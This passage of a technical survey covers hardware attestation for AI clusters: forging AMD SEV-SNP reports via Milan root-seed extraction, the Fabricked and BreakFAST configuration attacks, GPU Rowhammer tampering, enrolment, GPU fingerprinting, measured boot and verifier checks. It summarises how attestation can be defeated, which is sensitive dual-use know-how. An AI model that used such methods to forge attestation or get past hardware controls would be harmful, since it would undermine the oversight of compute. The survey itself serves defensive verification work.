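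AMD's chain also relies more than DICE on the check that allows only AMD-signed firmware to run. DICE mixes a hash of the code itself into the key, so a tampered version gets the wrong key. Because AMD uses a version number instead, a tampered version that passes the signature check gets the key for whatever number it carries. Shen and Qin suggest a DICE-like derivation as a possible fix, but AMD would lose the ability to sign as an older version and to ship several releases under one version number.

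### The root seed of EPYC Milan

In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed that software alone can recover the root seed on Milan. Anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every firmware version and forge a report for any of them, including versions that AMD hasn't released. A verifier that checks the signature and requires up-to-date firmware would accept the forged report.

AMD's design assumed that only the start-up code could learn the root seed, and that nobody could tamper with the fuses after manufacture. Shen and Qin defeated this design by combining two flaws. The first, which AMD had disclosed in 2021, allows unsigned code to run on the security processor of a machine with old firmware. The second is a missing protection on the fuses. The attacker needs full control of the host software and must be able to rewrite the motherboard's firmware, which can be done remotely through the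 management controller. They don't need to open the server or buy any equipment. Five years earlier, the attack in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and colleagues, 2021) required physical access to take the same kind of secret from AMD processors.

The finding is more damaging to AMD's promises than the memory attacks of 2025 because the attack requires only a hostile operator, which SEV-SNP is supposed to resist.

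AMD's public response, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), covers only the first flaw. AMD calls the problem a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021, and says the attack does not work on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward. When Shen and Qin reported the theft of the seed, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depended on the flaw AMD had already disclosed.

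An operator can put the old firmware back on their own machine, because Milan's permanent start-up code does not refuse old bootloaders. They can then take the root seed and sign for the current version. Neither updating the firmware on other machines nor raising the minimum version that the verifier accepts stops this. A higher minimum would be enough against an attacker who stopped after the first flaw, since they would have only an old version's key.

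A verifier can respond in two ways. It can reject all Milan chips by removing Milan's root certificate from its trusted list. This doesn't affect other generations, because each AMD product has its own root certificate, according to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023). Or it can accept only particular Milan chips whose host it trusts, because each chip has its own seed and an attacker who has extracted one chip's seed can't sign as another chip.

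Shen and Qin tested the EPYC 7413, one model in the Milan range. AMD's notice also lists the embedded version of Milan and the Threadripper PRO 59x5 WX workstation processors, which lack the version-bound key but share the vulnerable start-up code. In the Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations, an extra check on the decrypted firmware blocks the first flaw. Shen and Qin did not establish whether the fuses in those generations also lack the same protection. If they do, another way of running code on the security processor could expose those seeds too. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested had a Zen 4 processor, so the demonstrated attack would not work on it.

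AMD's reports warrant caution for reasons beyond Milan. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) described another attack, Mior, that lets a cloud host forge these reports.

### Enrolling the machines

A manufacturer's certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but the owner still has to establish which genuine chips are theirs. Enrolment does this by recording the keys and connecting them to an owner, a server and a place. The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, has a specification that covers much of enrolment. Under this specification, the owner gets a list of the device's identity keys, establishes trust in one of them, and issues the device a certificate from the owner's certificate authority.

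In the running example of 1,250 servers, a careful enrolment might start before shipment, with the manufacturer sending the laboratory a list of serial numbers and device identity certificates. For each server, the manufacturer also sends a platform certificate, which is a signed statement of the machine's components in the Trusted Computing Group's format. When the servers arrive, the laboratory sends each part a nonce and checks that the part signs it with a key on the list. It then records which keys belong to each server: those of its eight GPUs, its two CPUs, and its TPM if it has one.

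The record of which parts belong together would have made the TEE.fail attack harder, because the borrowed GPU evidence would have had to come from the same enrolled server as the stolen CPU key. An attacker who owns that server can still meet this condition, so the record is more useful to a laboratory than to a government checking an owner it suspects.

The laboratory also has to update its records whenever a GPU is replaced. If one GPU in twenty fails each year, technicians will replace 500 a year in this cluster, or about ten a week, and someone has to approve a new key each time. An insider who can approve replacements could enrol a GPU located in another building. The laboratory can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to match each new key to a delivery and each old key to a returned part.

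Enrolment can't undo tampering that happened earlier in the supply chain. A dishonest reseller could swap in a different genuine GPU, but the buyer would catch this by comparing its key with the manufacturer's list. The list would not help if the reseller, or someone in a warehouse, had copied the key from the right machine before delivery with an attack like TEE.fail. The laboratory would then enrol a key that a stranger also holds, and every later check would succeed for both of them. Buying directly from the manufacturer and tamper-evident packaging make this less likely, but neither can show that nobody has copied the key.

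An intermediary can also implant code in the firmware. Shen and Qin warn that the first Milan flaw allows this before delivery, while the machine still starts normally. Buyers who check SEV-SNP reports can see the old firmware version, but buyers who don't use SEV-SNP and owners of the affected Threadripper processors can't check this way. They can remove the implant by rewriting the motherboard's firmware chip with an official image, preferably before they record any measurements as normal.

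A government would probably need the manufacturer to enrol each GPU at the time of sale. If NVIDIA recorded who bought the GPU with each device identity key, inspectors who found a smuggled GPU could read its certificate and trace it to the original order. Each resale would make the record less useful unless the new owner had to register too.

### Anonymity and recognition

A key that lets an owner recognise a machine also lets anyone else who checks the key recognise it. If a person's computer signed with one key everywhere, two websites could compare records and find that they had the same visitor. The TPM's designers had to deal with this problem early because they intended the chip for personal computers.

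If every TPM held the same private key, their signatures would all look alike, but extracting the key from one chip would compromise every TPM in the world, and nobody could tell which chip it came from. The Trusted Computing Group first chose to use an intermediary called a privacy certificate authority. The TPM proves its identity to the authority, which certifies a fresh attestation key, and the verifier sees only the fresh key. The authority has to be available whenever a TPM needs a new certificate, and it can undo the anonymity by sharing its records with the verifier.

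Direct anonymous attestation, which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen introduced in 2004, removes the need to trust the intermediary with this information. An issuer checks the TPM once and gives it a credential. The TPM then signs with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the verifier that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. If a TPM's secret leaks and verifiers know it, they can block that TPM by testing whether the secret was used to produce a given signature. The original scheme was found to be insecure and had to be fixed. TPM 2.0 includes a later version, and Intel built a related scheme into its processors.

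This kind of anonymity causes trouble for access control. A laboratory can't restrict its model to its own servers if it can't tell them apart from other people's. A government that receives 10,000 anonymous signatures can't tell whether they came from 10,000 GPUs or from one GPU that signed 10,000 times.

AMD's processors can sign attestation reports with either of two keys. Reports signed with the VCEK include an ID for the chip, which some cloud providers dislike because it lets outsiders identify their hardware. AMD therefore also offers providers the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which it derives from a seed for the provider and whose certificate has no chip ID. Asad and colleagues consider the two keys equally good proof that a genuine AMD chip with a given firmware version signed the report. That is enough for a customer who will accept any of the provider's machines, but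 a laboratory that has enrolled particular chips should require the VCEK.

A pseudonym can sometimes satisfy both sides. The guide from the open-source project tpm2-software (2020) describes using one attestation key per verifier. A bank can then recognise a returning computer but can't match it with another company's records. The guide adds that a constant network address or host name can still identify the computer. Direct anonymous attestation has a similar option, in which signatures from one TPM to the same verifier can be linked. A government could use it to count distinct GPUs without learning their serial numbers. To trace a smuggled chip, the government would still need someone to hold the real identities, with rules about when to reveal them.

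The case for recognising each device seems stronger for large AI clusters than for GPUs in personal computers. Companies own the clusters, and they mostly risk revealing commercial secrets, such as the size of their fleet or which machines a customer uses. A permanent identifier in a personal computer could be used to track an individual.

### Recognising a chip by its flaws

In every scheme so far, a copied key works as well as the original. Physically unclonable functions address this by using tiny manufacturing differences that not even the factory can reproduce on demand. Some chips use these differences to rebuild a key each time they start, so there is no key to read while the power is off. An attacker who gets the key while the chip is running can still copy it. Other designs have no key. The verifier sends a challenge, the chip's physical quirks determine the response, and the verifier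 compares it with one it recorded earlier.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried the version without a key on ordinary GPUs, using only software. They want an alternative to NVIDIA's device identity keys because they expect that an adversary with laboratory equipment could extract those keys. The GPU's processors race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies between GPUs. This order is the fingerprint. The verifier sends a random seed that sets small delays, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. If the fingerprint never changed, an owner could record it once, move the GPU and keep replaying the recording.

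Tee and Happel rented 24 NVIDIA H200s and ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered record and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test of eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

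These results are encouraging, but 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs that the test could confuse, while the 10,000 GPUs in the running example form about 50 million. Checking whether a GPU matches its own record is easier than picking it out of 10,000, but a 1.2% error rate on that check would still produce 120 false alarms each round. Registration also takes time, because every check should use a new seed and each run lasts about 2.9 seconds. For weekly checks over five years, with eight registration runs per seed, the manufacturer would have to run each GPU for about an hour and 40 minutes before selling it.

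Tee and Happel haven't tested whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts, ageing and changes in temperature. Two other projects offer some evidence on stability. Both measure how long each of a GPU's processors takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, told two L40s apart with 100% accuracy, even though the cards' average delays differed by only 0.28 clock cycles. The pattern was unchanged after an hour at full load. They tested only two cards, so the result shows that cards of the same model can differ, but not how often two would look alike.

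Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, kept an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and found almost no change across 358 measurements. They also report separating two GPUs perfectly, but these were different models, an RTX 5090 with 170 processors and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the method can separate two GPUs of the same model. Another kind of fingerprint, based on small rounding differences in arithmetic, can't separate GPUs of the same model, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses it only to identify a GPU's model.

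The most serious gap in these tests is that nobody was trying to disguise the GPUs. A fingerprint is hard to copy only if an adversary can't simulate the GPU well enough to answer a new challenge in time. The adversary may own the GPU for years and can try as many seeds as they like. Tee and Happel suggest keeping several fingerprinting methods in reserve, so that an owner who has learned to fake one can't be sure what the next challenge will require. Until testers have tried hard to fake the responses, fingerprints are better as an extra check on a key than as a replacement for one. A key is also needed to sign a statement of what firmware the chip is running, because a fingerprint can only help identify the chip.

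## Proving what firmware and software a node is running

A key or a fingerprint identifies a chip, but an intruder may have replaced the firmware since the laboratory enrolled the node. Most servers use measured boot to record what they load. Each piece of software hashes the next piece before starting it and stores the hash in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite.

### Measured boot

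The chain starts with a small piece of firmware, the core root of trust for measurement, which nothing else measures. It hashes the next component, sends the hash to the TPM and hands over control. That component does the same for the one after it. A TPM has few registers, so it combines each new hash with the value already there:

new register = H(old register || H(component))

The symbol || means joining two strings end to end. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine resets.

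Suppose, as a toy example, that a server loads its main firmware, a bootloader and a kernel, whose three-digit hashes are 214, 587 and 903. The register starts at 0. For each component, the old register value is multiplied by 31, the component's hash is added, and the last three digits of the result become the new value.

| What the server loads | After 1st component | After 2nd | After 3rd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
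| Approved firmware, bootloader and kernel | 214 | 221 | 754 |
| The same, but one changed byte gives the bootloader the hash 046 | 214 | 680 | 983 |
| The approved components, with the kernel before the bootloader | 214 | 537 | 234 |

A verifier that expects 754 rejects the second and third servers. The altered bootloader could load a different kernel and still record 903, but it can't remove its own hash, because the firmware stored that hash before the bootloader ran. The attacker could only add a component that brings the register back to 754. In the toy version, a third component with the hash 674 would do this, and finding one would take about a thousand tries. A real hash such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a faster way to find a match than trial and error.

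The verifier can't tell from the register's final value which component changed. It may also have to accept many final values. If four components share a register and each has three approved versions, 81 final values are correct. The node therefore also sends a log of the individual hashes. The verifier recomputes the register's value from the log, which exposes any altered entry, and then checks the logged hashes against a list of only 12 approved ones.

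Measured boot records what loads but doesn't block any of it. In secure boot, each stage runs only code with an approved signature. Many machines use both. The whole measured boot record still depends on the first component. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology adds a second measured launch that the hardware enforces, and stores the hypervisor's initial state in further TPM registers, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Proof of Cloud*.

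### Registers in TDX, SEV-SNP and the GPU

Those TPM registers describe the host. A confidential virtual machine has its own start-up sequence, with virtual firmware, a kernel and applications, and Intel and AMD measure different amounts of it. Rezabek and colleagues match the parts to TPM registers like this:

| Part of the virtual machine | TPM registers | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
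| Firmware image | 0 | MRTD | Launch digest |
| Firmware data and settings | 1, 7 | RTMR 0 | None |
| Kernel, its initial files and boot options | 2–5 | RTMR 1 | None |
| Applications | 8–15 | RTMR 2 | None |

MRTD records the virtual machine's initial state. The runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) are updated with the formula above, so software can keep adding to them after launch. TDX has four RTMRs, the fourth of which is reserved. The registers are useful only if something fills them. When Google Cloud extended its Confidential Space service to Intel machines, it announced in *From clicks to clusters* that the RTMRs of its ordinary TDX virtual machines were "now populated as well".

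When the hypervisor launches a virtual machine, AMD's security processor calculates a 48-byte digest of the machine's initial memory and never measures that memory again. A customer who also wants to measure the kernel and applications has to extend the chain of measurements from inside the protected virtual machine, for example by putting code into the initial image that checks the kernel before loading it, or by running a software TPM there.

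Wilke (2021) showed that attestation in AMD's SEV and SEV-ES, the predecessors of SEV-SNP, did not detect when a malicious hypervisor rearranged the measured content in blocks of 16 bytes. The verifier received the correct hash even though the virtual machine would run different code, and the researchers used this to steal a disk encryption key. SEV-SNP fixes the problem by including each page's address in the measurement.

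NVIDIA's H100 reports each measurement separately. According to Gu and colleagues, the signed report has 64 records, each containing a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, along with its size and format. Another block of data gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU board). The verifier uses these versions to fetch two signed lists of approved values, called reference integrity manifests, and compares each record with them. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

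The word "driver" is misleading here. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer was surprised that a GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. A reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

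The CPU's evidence needs to cover the kernel driver, which negotiates the keys that protect all traffic to the GPU. A malicious driver could leak those keys while the GPU passed every check. On a TDX machine, the runtime registers can cover the driver. On an AMD machine, the launch digest covers it only if the customer has built a chain linking the digest to the driver.

### Where reference values come from

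NVIDIA generates its manifests when it builds each driver and VBIOS, and distributes them through a public service. An IETF page on that service shows one identifier per product and version for GPUs, network cards and switches. NVIDIA signs each manifest, so a verifier can detect a forged one.

The manufacturer also chooses which reference values to publish. For its switches, NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* includes only the registers that have the same value on every machine. The other registers depend on a machine's configuration, so the owner has to record their correct values for each machine. For network cards, NVIDIA lists only the measurements that it judges to affect security.

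Every update makes the old reference value wrong. The new value has to reach the verifier before the first machine restarts, or a good node will fail attestation. NVIDIA's verifier rejects any GPU whose driver or VBIOS version has no manifest, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users not to use such versions. An update can even change the format of the evidence. After a firmware update in October 2025, AMD-based confidential virtual machines on Google Cloud began producing a new version of the attestation report.

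In the running example, updating all 1,250 servers at 50 a day would take 25 days. During that time the verifier has to accept both versions, or the laboratory loses the use of most of its cluster. If the update fixes a security flaw, an attacker has those 25 days to exploit vulnerable nodes that still pass. The laboratory can reduce the risk by updating the nodes that hold its most sensitive models first and then requiring the new version for those models.

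Repairs can also make attestation fail. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper GPUs without a return by permanently turning off faulty memory channels. This changed the measurements, so genuine GPUs with repaired memory failed attestation until customers installed driver 550.127.05 or later. NVIDIA stressed that these failures were not a security problem and suggested showing its notice to security teams. But tampering would produce the same error, a measurement mismatch, so a security team that receives the notice should still confirm that the particular GPU was repaired.

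### Reproducible builds and public logs

A manufacturer's signature on a manifest shows who approved a hash, but not what the code does. A reproducible build partly solves this problem. If the developer publishes the source code and exact build instructions, anyone can compile the code and should get a byte-for-byte identical file with the same hash. Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons, such as storing the compilation time in the file.

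Reproducing a build in this way requires source code. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of the paravisor, a layer of software that some clouds run inside the confidential virtual machine, beneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft Azure's paravisor was closed-source until the company released OpenHCL. Before then, a customer could receive the paravisor's hash but could not rebuild the paravisor from source.

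Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which since 2024 has handled AI requests too complex for Apple devices, relies on a public log. In the launch announcement, quoted by Willison (2024) in *11th June 2024*, Apple promised that devices would send data only to nodes that can attest to "running publicly listed software". The list is an append-only log, meaning Apple can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. If Apple built a special version of the software to spy on one customer, that customer's phone would refuse to use it unless Apple had logged it. Once it was logged, outsiders could ask what it was.

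Apple also publishes the software images so researchers can check them against the logged measurements. According to a copy of its commitments on the ComputerBase forum, it does this within 90 days of logging a release, or when relevant updates become available if that is sooner. Until then, phones may trust a release that no outsider has examined, but Apple has already logged the hash and can't later substitute a different version.

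Most of what Apple publishes is machine code. SecurityWeek reports that Apple released the source code of a few important components, including the one that checks nodes' attestations and one that filters logs to avoid leaking data. Researchers have to work out what the rest does from the compiled program, which is slower than reading source code and more likely to miss a subtle backdoor. SecurityWeek also reports that Apple pays $50,000 to $1 million for qualifying flaws. Even with these limits, Apple allows much more inspection than most cloud companies do. When Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, it offered an external auditor's review of the design and described further transparency and attestation as future steps.

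PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres, using Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company counts the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base, rather than relying on confidential computing alone to protect workloads from the host. Both are therefore subject to the same publication rules as the rest of the trusted computing base. Google Cloud describes the host software as open source. Components that could leak user data if compromised need attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors, and an append-only ledger lists all the hardware in the fleet. Apple planned to phase in these protections over a summer preview period.

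A laboratory is unlikely to publish the software that serves its best model, since that could reveal trade secrets and help attackers look for flaws. It could still keep an append-only log of its software releases and open it to a few auditors. Customers would have to trust the auditors, who would need enough time and access to examine the releases.

### Settings that no measurement covered

Processors have thousands of settings that determine how their parts work together. Some of these settings can undo the protection without changing any measured code. AMD had anticipated this in general terms. Its threat model in Powell's *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (2022) includes a cloud provider that misconfigures the platform. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published two attacks of this kind, Fabricked and BreakFAST.

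AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules in the interconnect determine whether a request goes to main memory or to a device. The motherboard's start-up firmware sets some of these rules. SEV-SNP treats that firmware as potentially hostile, so AMD's security processor has to check the rules before turning on SEV-SNP's protection.

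In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found that the security processor did not check whether the rules were locked. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor and the start-up firmware could therefore corrupt the table that keeps the hypervisor out of protected memory, without needing physical access to the server.

In one test, the team started a malicious image and obtained a report that matched the harmless image every time. In another, a virtual machine passed attestation legitimately, and the attacker then switched on its debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read and change its memory. This took 1.59 milliseconds on average, and the virtual machine could not detect it. The signature and the firmware that produced it were both genuine, and no key left the chip, so a list of enrolled keys would not have caught the attack.

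*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) needs even less access, requiring control of the hypervisor but no changes to the start-up firmware. The security processor has the highest privileges on the chip, and it used them even for routine requests from the hypervisor. Combined with changes to the routing, this let the team use the security processor to alter settings that the hypervisor is not allowed to touch. They then forged attestation and enabled debug mode, as in Fabricked. Each attack succeeded in all 100,000 trials, and enabling debug mode took between 1 and 25 milliseconds.

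Fabricked tested only a Zen 5 processor, for lack of a suitable motherboard for older generations. BreakFAST worked on Zen 4 and Zen 5. On an unpatched Zen 4 server with H100s, like the one Gu and colleagues used, an attacker could have read data in the virtual machine before it reached the GPU, even if the GPU passed its own check.

AMD accepted both reports and fixed the flaws in firmware. This table combines AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), which covers Fabricked, with AMD's bulletin on BreakFAST (2026). The dates show when AMD sent the firmware to server makers, who still had to pass it on to operators.

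| Processors | Generation | Attack shown on it | Firmware fix | Minimum SNP version for Fabricked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPYC 7003 | Zen 3 | Neither | 2 December 2025 | 29, plus a mitigation bit |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | BreakFAST | 15 December 2025 | 28 |
| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | Both | 26 November 2025 | 5 |

AMD's summary of Fabricked mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", although the same notice lists fixes for generations as far back as Zen 3. For BreakFAST, AMD lists one of the two flaws as affecting Zen 3 and both as affecting the later generations.

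The last column gives the security version number that a verifier can require in the report. AMD's BreakFAST bulletin, published in May 2026, originally gave such values too, but AMD removed them on 24 September without stating a reason. The same firmware releases fix both attacks, so the minimum version listed for Fabricked seems the best available substitute. It is only indirect evidence, because AMD doesn't list it as proof of the BreakFAST fix. An operator can check the installed firmware release directly, but a remote customer would have to trust what the operator reports.

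AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a similar problem with another setting, an undocumented configuration bit that a hypervisor could use to corrupt the running state of a protected virtual machine. In a February bulletin, AMD (2026) listed 11 flaws affecting SEV-SNP that its own staff had found and fixed in its firmware. For some of these, AMD names a mitigation bit as well as a minimum version, so a verifier that compares only version numbers could accept a node without the full fix.

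Evidence from outside the processor can help guard against Fabricked, which requires altered start-up firmware. Some motherboards have a separate chip that allows only the vendor's signed firmware to start. SEV-SNP does not use this chip, but a laboratory could demand the chip's evidence alongside AMD's. BreakFAST would get past that check because it leaves the start-up firmware unchanged, so the laboratory would also have to measure the hypervisor. This is a strong argument for Apple's approach of inspecting the host. Customers who use confidential computing to avoid trusting the host gain less from the extra evidence, because it is only as reliable as the host's own measurements.

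It is unknown whether Intel and Arm have similar weaknesses. The Fabricked team wanted to study Intel as well, but gave up because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. Schlüter and colleagues note that Google's reviewers of TDX considered malicious start-up firmware and found no weakness, but complained about the lack of specifications and source code. AMD has published part of its security firmware, which helped both ETH teams. More flaws have been published in AMD's design, perhaps partly because outsiders can read more of it.

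### Changes after the measurement

Measured boot records the software as it was when it loaded. If an attacker later changes a program in memory, the hash in the register stays the same, so repeating the check does not detect the change.

Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated such a change on a GPU in 2026. Their attack, GPUBreach, uses Rowhammer, an effect in which repeated access to some memory cells flips bits in neighbouring ones. According to the university's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, a program running on the GPU could gain control of the GPU's memory and then, through flaws in NVIDIA's driver, of the whole computer. The attack took less than 20 seconds and worked with the standard hardware barrier between devices and main memory switched on.

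The team also changed a single instruction in an NVIDIA library that many AI programs use. This cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to roughly zero and barely affected response time. The copy of the library on disk would still have had the approved hash.

The team ran the full attack on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The GPUs in AI clusters, including the H100 and the B300, use HBM instead, and the university reports no test on HBM. The A6000 also predates confidential computing on GPUs, so the result does not show that an attested GPU is vulnerable. The team did confirm the driver flaw on other NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions. They told NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025. Google paid a bounty, and NVIDIA indicated that it may update its security guidance.

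An attacker must first run a program on the GPU, so the attack is more worrying for a cloud company that rents GPUs to strangers than for a laboratory whose cluster only serves one model. But many people can submit jobs to a laboratory's research cluster, and some of those jobs include models or code from the internet.

Designers can record or limit what changes after start-up. TDX's runtime registers can record each new program as it loads, but not changes to a program already in memory. PCC's rules forbid loading extra software that would widen anyone's privileged access, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. On Google's servers, Apple also replaces running copies of the shared inference software after a short time, so an attacker who corrupted one would have to start again.

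### Firmware that outsiders cannot inspect

NVIDIA keeps its firmware secret, so outsiders can't review its code and can only test the firmware from outside. Gu and colleagues did this by scanning the H100's control registers, which the host computer uses to configure the GPU. The host can normally change many of these registers, so confidential mode puts a firewall in front of them.

The team read the whole 16-megabyte control space in steps of four bytes, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on.

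| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall clearly works, because the number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. The 99.78% is harder to interpret, because a zero can mean that the firewall hides a register or that no register exists at that address, and an outsider can't tell which. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU, but it doesn't document what each of the 1,042 does. They could all be harmless temperature readings and status flags. The team only read the fields, so the scan doesn't show whether a host could change any of them. The team asked NVIDIA to explain what the fields do and why they have to stay open.

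A laboratory or a government with enough purchasing power could insist on seeing the firmware's source code under a confidentiality agreement. It would also need to reproduce the build to check that the firmware in the GPU came from the code it reviewed.

### Approved code and good behaviour

Code can pass every attestation check and still leak information. The H100s in the same study were untampered and ran genuine firmware signed by NVIDIA. The GPU and its driver encrypted the contents of their control messages but left much of the accompanying information readable in shared memory. A hostile host could use it to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some commands. Attestation correctly showed that the GPU was running code NVIDIA had approved, but that code protected less than customers might expect.

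How much a verifier can learn from a hash also depends on how much freedom the code leaves its user. An approved image that contains Python and the usual machine-learning libraries can serve a model to customers, train a new one, or copy the weights to an outside address, depending on the script the user runs. If the verifier checks only the image's hash, the evidence is identical in all three cases. The verifier can infer much more from the hash of a small program that loads one model, accepts prompts and returns text, with no way to log in or run anything else.

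Restricting the software like this suits a service such as PCC, where the code changes with each release, but fits badly with research, where it changes much more often. If 100 researchers each try five new versions of their training code a day, they produce 500 new hashes and far more code than reviewers could read. A laboratory can realistically approve the firmware, the operating system and the program that starts jobs, and leave the training code to ordinary access rules and code review. A government that wants to know whether a foreign cluster is training a prohibited model faces the same difficulty with less access. The approved software would be the same whether the model was prohibited or permitted.

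## Checking a node's evidence

A server with a confidential virtual machine and eight GPUs sends evidence from at least two makers' chips, and no single signature covers all of it. The verifier has to check each maker's part. It also has to establish that the parts come from one machine, and that this machine is at the other end of the connection. Several published designs check every signature correctly but don't establish which machine is at the other end.

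### The steps in order

For a node with Intel's TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, the verifier goes through seven steps:

| Step | What the verifier learns | What gets through if it skips the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Send a nonce | The node signed the evidence after this request | Evidence recorded before someone changed the node |
| 2. Check both certificate chains against its own copies of the roots | Genuine Intel and NVIDIA chips hold the signing keys | Evidence that an attacker signed with home-made keys |
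| 3. Ask whether the makers have revoked any certificate | No maker has withdrawn a key in the chain | Evidence signed with a key that the maker knows is stolen |
| 4. Check security version numbers and debug settings | The firmware is recent, and the host can't use debug mode to read protected memory | A genuine chip with a published flaw |
| 5. Compare measurements with reference values | The node loaded approved software | A genuine, patched chip running an attacker's software |
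| 6. Apply the policy | This node suits this job | An approved type of machine that belongs to a stranger |
| 7. Sign a result token | Nothing new, but other services can now check the result | A "pass" that anyone on the network could forge |

Most of these steps involve a choice. For the nonce, the verifier has to decide how long to wait for an answer. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, can check CPU and GPU evidence in one request, but Intel (2026) warns that the nonce may expire if NVIDIA's part of the check is slow. A longer limit avoids this but gives an attacker more time to fetch an answer from another machine.

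At the second step, the CPU's chain is less direct than the GPU's. An Intel confidential virtual machine can't sign evidence for outsiders, so it produces a local report, which a separate program, the quoting enclave, turns into a signed "quote". A key specific to the processor certifies the quoting enclave's key, and the processor key's certificate leads up to Intel's root. The security company CENSUS describes these two links in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), its evaluation of an early-access Google Cloud machine with Intel CPUs and H100 GPUs. The CENSUS team rebuilt the quoting enclave from source code and got the same hash as Intel's signed version.

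NVIDIA needs to be able to revoke stolen GPU keys because it can't wait for their certificates to expire. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. The verifier checks each certificate with NVIDIA's online revocation service. If it accepts a node when the service doesn't respond, an operator with a stolen key may only have to block the query to pass. If it rejects the node, an outage at NVIDIA can stop legitimate nodes from working.

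The verifier can rarely accept or reject a machine on its version numbers alone. It compares them with a table that Intel publishes for each type of processor, and gives the machine a status. Some statuses fall between "UpToDate" and "OutOfDate". For example, "SWHardeningNeeded" means that the firmware is current but the software inside the TEE may need its own defences against a known flaw. The verifier can accept this status if the software's hash matches a version known to have those defences.

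A patched AMD machine may look out of date because it is still signing with its old key while it waits for a new certificate. Its report can name the newer firmware in another field, but someone who stole the old key could forge that field. Accepting such a machine for a few days is reasonable if the update fixed something unrelated to keys. If the old firmware had a flaw that exposed its key, the verifier should wait for the new certificate.

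A verifier also has to interpret the measurements. The CENSUS team calculated the expected value of the register for the kernel in advance, and the actual value matched. The next register, which can record applications, stayed at zero because the test image started its kernel directly. That zero was correct but gave a verifier no information about the applications. The team could reproduce the hash of Google's virtual firmware with a Google tool, though Google had not published the source code. They found no supported way to rebuild the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates virtual machines, so they had to treat its hash as an opaque value.

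Some mismatches come from known faults. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that GPU attestation may fail at measurement record 9, and that fully stopping and restarting the virtual machine works around the problem, though rebooting from inside it doesn't. Refusing the node until it has been fully restarted loses some computing time but keeps the check intact, whereas a verifier set to ignore record 9 would also pass a real change to that component.

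The policy then has to require everything the job needs. Intel's sample result includes one true-or-false value for all the GPUs, followed by each GPU's identifier, driver version and individual checks. A policy that reads only the overall value would accept one GPU from a server that should have eight, or eight genuine GPUs that belong to someone else. A laboratory that has enrolled its machines should compare the identifiers with its list.

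### The result token

The verifier puts its findings into a token, usually a JSON Web Token, which is a short, signed text file. The relying party checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is correct. CENSUS advises also comparing the measurements in the token with those in the original quote. A relying party that checks only the verdict has moved its root of trust from the chip to the verification service. During testing, CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service, which it described as non-malicious and reported to Intel. It argues that such inconsistencies can undermine attestation if nobody checks the result independently.

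The lifetime of the token determines how many servers a verifier outage affects. Suppose the 1,250 servers in the running example renew their tokens only on expiry, at times spread evenly over the day. With 24-hour tokens, a one-hour outage leaves about 52 servers without a valid token. With one-hour tokens, it leaves all 1,250 without one by the end of the hour. But a server that stops meeting the requirements just after its check can keep a 24-hour token for almost a day. A laboratory could use short tokens for the few nodes that hold its best model and longer ones elsewhere.

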